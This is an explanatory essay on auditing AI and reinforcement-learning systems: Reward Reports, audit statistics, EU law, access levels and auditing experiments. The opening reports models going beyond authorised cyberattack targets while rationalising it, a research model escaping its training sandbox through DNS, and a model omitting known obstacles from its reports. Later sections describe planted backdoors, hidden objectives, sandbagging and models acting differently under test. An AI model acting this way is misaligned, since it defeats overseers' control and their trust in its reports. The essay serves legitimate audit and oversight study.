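Two tests of GPT-6 Astra also show that a measured violation rate may mean little outside the test that produced it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The test was inspired by the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often a model carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives AISI's figures.

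| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | no figure | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unsanctioned attack | 0% (smaller set of tests) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor on OpenAI's test but more than four times worse on AISI's. AISI ran its exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Even so, the model attacked unlisted targets in some runs where the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. In others, it acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Under a 1 percent limit on unauthorised actions, the model would have passed one test and failed the other.

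OpenAI strengthened an outside layer of protection that autumn. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot through a gap in the handling of DNS, the internet's address system. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The designers' picture of the environment had left out one exit, just as a shield designed for dry roads does not account for ice.

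OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for other ways to escape their restricted environments, and they found several. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents had escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October with internet access cut off. Better isolation restricts what an agent can reach during training, but doesn't by itself make the agent less inclined to try to escape.

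Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to the card's main findings, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The press reports give no figure for the standard that GPT-6.1 missed, so their readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met it.

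## What would a transparency audit examine?

OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra contain test results but don't show whether training put a limit on unauthorised actions. The usual formats for documenting machine learning, datasheets and model cards, have no place for the reward, the cost or the limit used in training. A datasheet covers why someone collected a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A model card covers a finished model's recommended uses, main test results and known ethical problems.

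Suppose a company trains two delivery robots with the same sensors, network and simulator, but limits one to 0.04 close passes per trip and the other to 0.07. Their datasheets could be identical. Their model cards would give different averages, but a resident who read them wouldn't learn that the difference came from limits someone had chosen. A learning robot also produces much of its own data. If it always takes the slow route, it collects nothing new about the fast one, so its data partly reflects its past policy.

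*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) traces the difficulty to three kinds of feedback and illustrates them with a thermostat. In control feedback, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room gets cold. In behavioural feedback, a smart thermostat changes its own rule based on how well the old one worked. In exogenous feedback, the world outside the system's model changes in response. For example, households come to expect finer control of their heating, and the load on the electricity grid shifts.

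Exogenous feedback could make the delivery robot look safer than it is. If pedestrians learn to avoid the pavement on the fast route, there are fewer close passes, but the people who used to walk there are worse off. An auditor could detect this only by comparing pedestrian counts from before and after the robots arrived.

### Four design choices and their risks

The same white paper links each of four design choices to a risk it creates. The first choice is the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent plans and which effects it can consider. A self-driving car may slam on the brakes just before every stop sign if its horizon is too short, or crawl along to save fuel for a junction miles away if its horizon is too long. A longer horizon also needs more information about more people. This creates a risk that Gilbert and colleagues call "inappropriate flow", in which information reaches people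 or companies that shouldn't have it under the norms of the setting. Part of the horizon is easy to audit, because the discount factor γ is a number in the training settings.

Defining the reward creates the risk of reward hacking, also called specification gaming. In the white paper's example, designers reward an agent for getting closer to the exit of a maze, and it goes round the maze instead of through it. Designers can look for such problems by removing one term of the reward at a time and watching how the agent's behaviour changes. Several versions of the reward may still work equally well, so an auditor also needs to know which alternatives the designers rejected and why.

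Designers also choose what information the agent receives. Tesla decided to rely on cameras alone for its Autopilot software, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar. Gilbert and colleagues object that Tesla published no account of how this choice affected, for instance, the distance its cars keep from the vehicle in front. They warn that authorities might end up redesigning roads to suit the sensors of a dominant company's cars, a risk they call "regulatory capture". This stretches the term, which normally describes a regulator serving the industry it oversees. In a simpler failure, Neufeld's Pac-Man couldn't follow a rule about blue ghosts until its inputs included colour.

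The last choice is whether to train several agents together. The white paper cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once others learn to respond to it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly erased about a trillion dollars in market value. Two delivery companies could have a milder version of this problem. If both send their robots down the slow route whenever the fast one is busy, the slow route may become crowded, even though each company's robots passed their tests alone.

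The four risks overlap more than this pairing suggests. In CoastRunners, for example, the boat made the score a bad measure even though no other learning agent was involved. The list is more useful as a set of questions for an auditor than as a classification.

### The parts of a Reward Report

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) presents the proposal as a six-part template. It includes a completed example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve with user feedback.

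| Part | Main questions | BlenderBot 3, as of January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom can people contact? | Meta AI; training began in June 2022; apparently no single contact |
| Optimisation intent | What is the goal, and which measures are inside and outside the reward? | To keep up a conversation and learn from feedback; some measures of success undecided |
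| Institutional interface | Whom does it affect, and how can they contest its decisions? | Users and the public; no direct recourse beyond votes and comments |
| Implementation | How did designers build the reward, and how do they measure its parts? | Reward based on minimising safety risk; measurement left blank |
| Evaluation | What standards must it meet, and do the tests predict real use? | Several safety tests, but no pass mark |
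| System maintenance | What triggers a review, and what has changed? | No published schedule or triggers; no updates to the chatbot |

The log of changes is the main difference from a model card. In it, designers record what they changed, why, and what they expected to happen, so later readers can compare the expectation with the result.

An auditor can learn as much from the gaps in the BlenderBot 3 example as from its answers. One part lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as performance measures, alongside automatic safety checks, while another describes the reward as minimising safety risk. An outsider can't tell from these how many thumbs-up votes would outweigh one safety warning, or whether the system makes that trade at all. Meta's designers helped with the report, but much of it relies on public documents, so a gap could mean either that Meta hadn't made a decision or that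 it hadn't published it.

User feedback in this example is also a weak measure of the chatbot's quality. Users reacted positively to only about 4 percent of the larger model's messages and flagged 1.15 percent as off topic. If users flag only one in ten off-topic messages, the true rate is 11.5 percent. Gilbert and colleagues warn that the chatbot may be far more inappropriate or unhelpful than the feedback indicates. Meta planned to train later versions on this feedback, which would carry the error into those versions.

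A second example, an imagined trial of traffic control on a Californian freeway, shows how much an outsider can work out from a complete reward. At each step, the agent that guides the automated cars receives

25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(0, 1 − hᵢ),

where v is the overall speed of the traffic in metres per second and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between automated car i and the car ahead. Bringing the traffic 1 metre per second closer to the target speed of 25 earns 1 point. A car that follows the next one at half a second costs 0.05. The designers have therefore made a small gain in speed worth as much as twenty cars tailgating, whether or not they meant to.

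A crash ends the episode without a separate penalty, so the agent loses up to 25 points for every remaining step. According to the example, an episode lasts an hour and has 1,800 steps of 0.2 seconds, but an hour contains 18,000 such steps. An auditor would have to check the training code to find out whether an agent that crashes at the start loses up to 45,000 points or up to 450,000.

### The auditor's checklist

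A Reward Report is the developer's own account, so an auditor has to compare it with records and the system's behaviour. The checks below come from how constrained training works, not from a published standard.

| What to check | Evidence | Access needed | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, cost, limit and approval | Training code and settings; signed decisions | Code and internal documents | The code differs from the stated reward or cost, or no named person approved the limit |
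| Training environment | Simulator settings; measurements from the place of use | The simulator and site data | Training left out conditions that are common in use |
| Multiplier and violations | Logs of every training run, including abandoned ones | Raw training logs | Missing runs, a final cost above the limit, or a multiplier that doesn't fit the stated rewards and costs |
| Per-episode results | The cost of each episode, with date, place and software version | Raw test and operating records | The average is within the limit, but the worst days or places are beyond what the developer promised |
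| Overrides by safety layers | The number of overrides and the reason for each; simulated tests without the layer | The layer's logs and the simulator | Overrides are missing from the log or rising without an investigation |
| Changes after deployment | Version history, a digital fingerprint of the running software, and repeat tests | Deployed machines and update records | The running version isn't the one that passed the tests |

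An auditor can identify some failures from the facts alone, such as a mismatch between two versions of the software. Other failures depend on a standard set beforehand. For example, an auditor can report that a robot had 40 close passes on its worst day, but can call this a failure only if the company or a regulator has set a daily maximum.

A normative supervisor like Neufeld's could log which norm blocked an action, whereas a simple collision filter might log only that it intervened. The abandoned training runs matter because a developer who trains twenty policies and keeps the one with the best test result has probably chosen one that did well partly by luck.

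Gilbert and colleagues' white paper proposes Reward Reports for trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups. These readers would have very different access to the information in the table. A residents' association could count close passes from the pavement, which covers part of the row on per-episode results. It would need the company's cooperation or a legal power for almost everything else.

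### Publishing, explaining and verifying

"Transparency" can mean publishing a document, explaining a decision or verifying a claim. The delivery company publishes a document when it announces its limit of 0.04. It explains a decision when a display on the robot shows that a random draw sent it down the fast route. An auditor verifies a claim by watching the robot and counting.

Success in one of these doesn't imply success in another. When the faulty sensor misses half the close passes on the fast route, the published limit is genuine and the display is accurate on every trip, but the robot causes nearly twice as many close passes as the limit allows. An auditor could also confirm that a robot keeps to the limit of 0.04 without anyone learning what its reward is.

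BlenderBot 3 had much of the first two. Meta published the underlying language model and model cards, and users could click on a message to see whether the chatbot had searched the internet, used its memory or detected a sensitive topic. None of this showed how often its answers were unsafe. Explanations can even make errors harder to catch. Gilbert and colleagues cite research in which doctors were more likely to accept an algorithm's incorrect recommendation if it came with a paragraph of reasoning.

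### What the rules require

European law contains duties of all three kinds, but most of those that concern what a system optimises are duties to write something down.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must provide | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical documentation | Authorities and official assessment bodies |
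| AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models, since August 2025 | Technical documentation | The EU's AI Office, on request |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms with recommender systems, except the smallest firms | The main parameters, in the terms and conditions | The public |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines | A yearly independent audit | The auditor and regulators; the public sees a version of the report |

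The AI Act comes closest to requiring a Reward Report. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, in the text of 27 July 2026, the provider of a high-risk system must write the documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The minimum contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, include "what the system is designed to optimise for", the main design choices and the reasons for them, and why the performance measures are appropriate. They also include signed and dated test reports, a description of relevant changes over the system's life, and a plan for monitoring it in use.

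In their 2023 paper on Reward Reports, Gilbert and colleagues criticised proposed AI rules, including the EU's draft, for often assuming that systems stay the same. The duties to update the documentation and record changes answer part of that criticism. But Annex IV doesn't specifically mention a cost limit, the person who approved it, violations during training or overrides by a safety layer. Providers could report all of these under design choices and testing, but a less conscientious one could describe the optimisation in a sentence.

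Article 43 of the Act lets the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so the documentation does not amount to an outside audit. Authorities can examine the documents, but the public has no general right to read them. Smaller firms may use a simplified form for the documentation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the Act's high-risk duties in July 2026, days before they were due to begin. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the documentation must include details of the development process.

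Annex IV may not apply to the delivery robot at all, because the robot may well count as machinery. The amendment moved machinery to a different part of the Act, which allows the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI to be excluded, according to Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. The main source of rules would then be the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. White & Case note that the EU still has to add the high-risk AI requirements for such products through further legislation.

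The Digital Services Act covers recommenders like Kuaishou's if they operate in the EU. Under Article 27, a platform must state which criteria matter most in choosing what users see, and why. It could comply by explaining that watch time counts most, without giving a weight, a limit or the name of whoever approved them. Article 37 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. To check the Article 27 statement properly, the auditor would compare it with the working system, much as in the first row of the checklist. But the auditor's opinion is about compliance with the Act, which doesn't set a limit on any particular harm.

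Existing standards cover part of the audit method. ISAE 3000, which accountants use to audit non-financial claims, distinguishes reasonable assurance from limited assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and concludes only that nothing suggested the claim was wrong. The rules for audits under the Digital Services Act require reasonable assurance. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) lets an organisation get a certificate for how it manages AI, but the organisation could hold that certificate while its robots exceed their cost limit. IEEE 7001 (2021) defines levels of transparency for groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. None of these three standards includes a test of whether a learned policy stays within a cost limit, and many of the technical standards for the AI Act are still in preparation.

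### Auditing the delivery robot

Suppose the delivery company claims that its robot averages at most 0.04 close passes a trip and has fewer than one collision in 1,000 trips. The auditor confirms which version of the software is running and who approved the limit, then has observers watch 400 randomly chosen trips. The robot takes the fast route on 300 of them. Its log contains 16 close passes, exactly 0.04 a trip, but the observers count 31. If the true average were 0.04, fewer than one in 1,000 such samples would have a count that high, so the auditor rejects the first claim.

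The training log helps to explain why. With accurate counts, the multiplier should have settled around 44.4, but in the log it settled around 100. Since the fast route earns 4 more than the slow one, the difference in close passes recorded during training must have been only 4/100 = 0.04, not 0.09. A sensor that misses half the close passes on the fast route would produce this smaller difference. Few real systems are simple enough for an auditor to calculate the right multiplier by hand, but a large change in the multiplier between two training runs would still deserve an explanation.

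For the collision claim, the auditor plans a test that the robot passes only if it has no collisions at all. If the true probability of a collision is 1 in 1,000, the probability of n clean trips in a row is 0.999ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, this has to be at most 5 percent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The auditor therefore needs 2,995 trips without a collision. A robot that averages one or more collisions per 1,000 trips would pass this test at most 5 percent of the time, which is what 95 percent confidence means here. The probability that this particular robot is safe also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand, so it need not be 95 percent.

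Good robots often fail this test:

| True collision rate | Chance of 2,995 clean trips |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 58,000 | 95% |

The auditor can instead allow one collision in 4,742 trips, which gives the same confidence. But the auditor has to choose the test before seeing any results. If the auditor starts with 2,995 trips and switches to the longer test only after seeing a collision, a robot with a true collision rate of 1 in 1,000 trips passes about 7.6 percent of the time. A company could also get a pass by chance by repeating the test. If it ran the shorter test ten times on such a robot, it would have a 40 percent chance of at least one collision-free result to show the auditor.

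The calculation also assumes that the trips are independent. Suppose the robot collides only on icy days, which make up one day in fifty, and then on 5 percent of trips. Its average is still exactly 1 in 1,000. At 100 trips a day, the test takes about 30 days, and there is a 55 percent chance that none of them is icy, so the robot would pass more than half the time instead of 5 percent. If the company used 50 robots and finished in a day, the chance of passing would rise to 98 percent, because the test would cover only one day's weather.

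The test trips also have to match the trips the claim covers in their mix of routes, hours and seasons. The policy has to stay the same throughout the test, so the calculation is invalid if the robot keeps learning or receives an update halfway. The test also has to record every collision. If the robot's bumper registers only half of them, 2,995 trips without a recorded collision support only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 500.

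The auditor can't check all of this by counting trips, and a careful finding would include the conditions in which the trips were made. The auditor might report that one version of the software made 2,995 trips on two named routes in April and May, that independent cameras recorded no collision, and that the street was never icy. A city that wanted to allow the robots in January would then know to ask for a test on icy streets.

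## What can an audit miss?

A robot can pass every test in an audit and still be dangerous in situations the tests didn't cover. Training doesn't prevent this, because it depends on total reward and total cost, and many policies can have the same totals. These policies may differ only in a few rare situations.

Suppose the delivery robot's routes run past 1,024 garden gates, and each trip passes one at random. At 1,023 gates, the robot waits for anyone coming out, but at the remaining one it pushes past them, which makes no difference to its reward. There are 1,024 possible robots of this kind, one for each gate, and they all earn the same return. Even if somebody is always standing at that gate, pushing past them adds only about 0.001 close passes per trip, so an average limit of 0.04 hardly restricts it. But the person who lives there has a close pass every time the robot comes by.

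### How long the search takes

*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) calculates how much testing it takes to find such a difference. In the paper's model, the auditor knows that the policy is one of M equally likely candidates and wants to find out which. For each query, the auditor picks a situation and learns exactly what the policy would do there. No query can expose more than b of the candidates. For the gates, M is 1,024, and b is 1 because testing a gate reveals only whether that gate is the bad one.

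The proof takes four steps:

1. After n queries, the auditor has tested for at most nb candidates. The probability that the true one is among them is at most nb/M.
2. If it isn't, the remaining M − nb candidates would all have given the same answers. The auditor has to guess, and is right with probability 1/(M − nb).
3. The probability of having to guess and guessing right is therefore (M − nb)/M × 1/(M − nb) = 1/M.
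4. Adding the two gives a probability of success of at most **(nb + 1)/M**.

With n queries, the auditor's chance of finding the bad gate is at most (n + 1)/1,024, so a 90 percent chance requires at least 921 queries. Testing the gates in a different order doesn't reduce this number. If each query could test 16 gates, the minimum would fall to 58.

An auditor who watches random trips needs about 3,066 of them to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the bad gate at least once, compared with 973 tests at chosen gates. The number is higher because many trips pass gates the robot has already passed.

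A simulator could run 921 queries very quickly, but the number of situations doubles with every yes-or-no feature that might matter, such as whether it is raining or whether the pedestrian has a dog. Ten features make 1,024 combinations, and forty make about 1.1 trillion. If the robot misbehaves in exactly one of those 1.1 trillion, an auditor running 1,000 queries a second would need about 31 years for a 90 percent chance of finding it.

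### Why variety alone isn't a problem

Having many candidates doesn't always make an audit hard. Shihab and colleagues give the example of an agent that crosses an 8×8 grid from one corner to the opposite one. There are 3,432 shortest routes, all with the same return. The auditor asks what the agent does on the first square, moves to the square the agent chooses, and asks again. After 14 queries, the auditor knows the whole route.

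This works because each answer rules out many candidates. Half the routes start by going right and half by going down, so the first query eliminates 1,716 of them. With the gates, a query that finds nothing wrong eliminates only one of 1,024 candidates.

Audits are therefore hardest when the differences are rare and isolated. One example is a planted backdoor, which makes a system misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. An accidental fault may be easier to find, because a neural network often treats similar situations alike. A robot that pushes past people at one gate, for example, may well do so at others. The theorem doesn't show how common isolated faults are, because Shihab and colleagues designed the hard cases to meet its conditions.

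### When the answers are noisy

So far, each query has revealed the policy's exact probabilities. An auditor watching a robot sees only the action it happens to take. Suppose there are 256 candidate situations. In 255 of them, the robot turns left half the time, and in the other one it turns left 54 percent of the time. In the notation of Shihab and colleagues, this shift of 0.04 is the product of two numbers, ρ and Δ, which are both 0.2. The number of samples the auditor needs grows in proportion to

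M/(ρ²Δ²) = 256/0.0016 = 160,000.

The auditor has 625 samples for each situation. With that many, chance typically moves the measured share of left turns by 2 percentage points, and the auditor is looking for a shift of 4. Because there are so many situations to compare, about six normal ones would show a shift at least that large by chance.

The figure of 160,000 samples is only a rough scale, because the proof does not specify a constant factor. A method that also keeps false alarms rare needs more samples, and the cautious method that Shihab and colleagues describe would use about 4.4 million. By a standard calculation, about 1.1 million would limit the risk of any false alarm to 5 percent and give a 95 percent chance of finding the odd situation. At one minute per sample on a real robot, even 160,000 samples would take 111 days of continuous testing.

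Larger shifts are much easier to detect. Shihab and colleagues also applied their theory to simulated robots in a maze with 80 places where a trigger might be. The formula gave 4,000 samples when the trigger changed the robot's action by 0.1, but only 160 when it changed the action by 0.5.

### Staying close to an audited policy

Constrained training can help by reducing the number of candidates. Shihab and colleagues propose starting from a reference policy π₀ that people already trust, and training the new policy to maximise

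J(π) − λD(π, π₀).

D is the distance between the two policies, based on how often they take each action in each situation. It runs from 0 if they match to 1 if they never take the same action in the same situation. λ is a fixed weight that the developer chooses.

Suppose that the reference earns the highest possible return and that training gets within α of the best penalised score. The reference pays no penalty, so the new policy must score at least the reference's return minus α. It can't earn a higher return than the reference, so its own penalty can be at most α. This means that λD ≤ α, or

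**D ≤ α/λ.**

Shihab and colleagues checked this on a 6×6 grid with 252 shortest routes. The reference went right five times and then down five times, and α was 0.01.

| Weight λ | Greatest distance allowed | Routes left to search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 252 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

Ruling out bad behaviour in rare situations takes a much larger weight λ, because those situations contribute little to the distance. A robot that pushes past people at one gate in 1,024 is only about 0.001 away from a robot that never does. With the same α, λ would have to exceed 10.24 to rule out the first robot, about a hundred times the weight that left a single route on the grid.

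A large weight can also prevent improvements. Suppose the trusted robot always takes the slow route. A new robot that takes the fast route on one trip in three would earn 1.33 more per trip, but its distance from the trusted one is a third. Any λ above 4 makes the penalty larger than the gain, so the company gives up the extra reward. The guarantee is also weaker, because the reference is not the best policy available. If the gap is the difference between the best return and the reference's return, the distance can be as large as (α + gap)/λ.

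The reference policy must also be trustworthy. If it pushes past people at one gate, a policy that stays close to it will probably do the same, and whoever audited the reference had to search the same 1,024 gates for such faults. A long record helps, since a robot that has made a million trips has passed each gate nearly a thousand times. But that record is less reassuring if a school has since opened on the route. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the reference needs to be trustworthy and that distance is hard to measure in large systems.

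RLHF uses a similar penalty to keep a language model near its starting point, but the penalty makes an audit easier only if someone has already audited that starting point.

### What each level of access allows

The theorem applies to an auditor who can only put questions to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish this from three deeper kinds of access:

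| Access | What the auditor gets | Example with the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for chosen inputs | Place the robot at a gate and watch |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | Read the probability that it takes each route |
| White-box | The whole model, with the ability to retrain it | Use the network's weights to search for situations where it pushes past people |
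| Outside-the-box | Code, data, documents and internal test results | Check the reward and the cost limit used in training |

Even grey-box access can greatly reduce the testing an audit needs. In the noisy example, an auditor who can read the robot's probabilities needs 230 queries for a 90 percent chance of finding the odd situation among 256, while one who has to estimate the probabilities needs about 160,000 samples.

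Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box access isn't enough. There are too many possible inputs to test, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. The auditor also can't examine parts of the system separately, for example to see how often a robot would pass too closely without its shield. A developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, an auditor can use the network's gradients to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour instead of trying inputs one at a time.

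*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the milder view that black-box access is the necessary minimum. It points out that black-box tests examine what the system does and work for any kind of model. An auditor who reads the code but never watches the robot could miss a faulty sensor. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

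Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model's output probabilities can reveal its size and structure. They think developers can probably manage these risks, for example by letting auditors run tests on the company's servers without copying the model. They also treat information and time as separate parts of access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

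Most auditors have had limited access to models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that outsiders generally get only black-box access before release.

### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well auditors do by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with four teams, and three found the hidden objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents later attempting the same task. A single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time, often because it held on to an early mistaken theory. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were key to success, and an outsider with only black-box access could have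 done neither. Anthropic warns that it also used this task to develop the agents, so the result may not carry over to other models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test with 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret preference for one country's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

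With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent and needed only black-box access. This tool used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. White-box tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models to audit, but lowered it slightly on models trained more strongly not to confess. One white-box tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3 percent. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

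*How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that white-box methods had mixed effects in audits of 163 models with planted biases in medical reasoning. All three methods helped auditors find biases about race, but one made biases about age harder to find.

These results show that access is of little use to an auditor who can't interpret what it reveals. In one case, a white-box tool correctly pointed Sheshadri and colleagues' agent to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the fault. The results don't refute Casper and colleagues, who consider what an auditor could do with more access.

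The results also fit the theorem's distinction between common and isolated differences. Just by chatting, the agent could reliably find behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation, such as flattery, but it rarely discovered that one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. It did much better with a tool that had the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. When a model could face a huge number of situations, the best approach may be to look for evidence of which ones to test.

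Every model in AuditBench had something to find, but an auditor of a real system can't assume that. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included harmless models as well, and auditors had to decide which of five models were hiding abilities. After up to 160 person-hours without permission to retrain the models, they classified one correctly. They missed one that was hiding its abilities and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain, they classified two correctly, whereas coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few to estimate a general success rate, and a separate team had designed these to mislead the auditors.

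| Test | Auditor | Access or tools | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Various auditing tools | 3 of 4 teams |
| Same objective, Anthropic | One AI agent | Chat, training data and internal activity | 13% of runs |
| Same objective, Anthropic | Many AI agents, findings pooled | The same | 42% of runs |
| AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Chat only | 35.5% of runs |
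| AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% of runs |
| AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Chat and the least successful white-box tool | 22.3% of runs |
| Hidden abilities, Taylor and colleagues | Human team | Chat and internal activity | 1 of 5 models |
| Hidden abilities, Taylor and colleagues | Human team | The same, plus retraining | 2 of 5 models |

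The rows aren't directly comparable, because the faults, auditors and definitions of success differ. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, since narrow training tends to leave clear traces. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested, so good behaviour in an audit may not carry over to everyday use.

### Missing records and limited scope

Even a perfect search covers only what the developer makes available. If the developer's simulator includes 900 of the 1,024 gates, an auditor who tests all 900 still has a 12 percent chance of missing the bad one.

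Missing records cause a similar problem. Suppose a log should cover 1,000 trips but 50 are missing, and the other 950 include 38 close passes, or 0.04 per trip. If the missing trips are like the rest, that average is right. But the robot may have lost its connection in a crowded underpass and had a close pass on each of those trips, which would make the true average 0.088. Unless the auditor can find out why the trips are missing, they can only report a range from 0.038 to 0.088 and cannot tell whether the robot is within its limit.

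*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Most assessments also examine a system at a single moment, although companies update their systems often. The paper proposes that auditors choose their own criteria, widen the scope when they find a problem, and disclose their financial ties to the developer. Auditors should also state the conditions each finding depends on. The finding should lapse when those conditions change, and automated monitoring should detect the changes.

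Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor has to take on trust. The first is the best anyone currently achieves, but the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think the third or fourth level is feasible yet.

The timing of an audit also affects what the auditor can see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which itself evaluates AI models, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

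Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR, so far the only evaluator in the top tier, can also publish without approval, but Anthropic may ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can then publicly disclose the removal and say whether it thinks it was justified.

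OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

All of these arrangements are voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish. It also reports that Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

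## Have audits reduced harm?

Observers counted 31 close passes by the delivery robot, but its log recorded 16. An audit like this can have four results: the auditor publishes a report, the report reveals a fault (here, a faulty sensor), the company repairs it, and robots brush past fewer pedestrians.

Each of these can happen without the next. With a working sensor and the same limit, the robot's close passes would fall from about 78 to 40 in every 1,000 trips. But if the company repaired the sensor and raised the limit to 0.08, the rate would stay about the same. Even if close passes fell, the reason might be something other than the audit, such as the council widening the pavement. To find out, someone would have to compare the robot with unaudited robots.

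### Naming companies with biased products

In the best-known comparison of this kind, a 2018 audit called Gender Shades tested how well programs from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (the maker of Face++) label a face as male or female. The audit named the companies in its published results. All three programs made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women.

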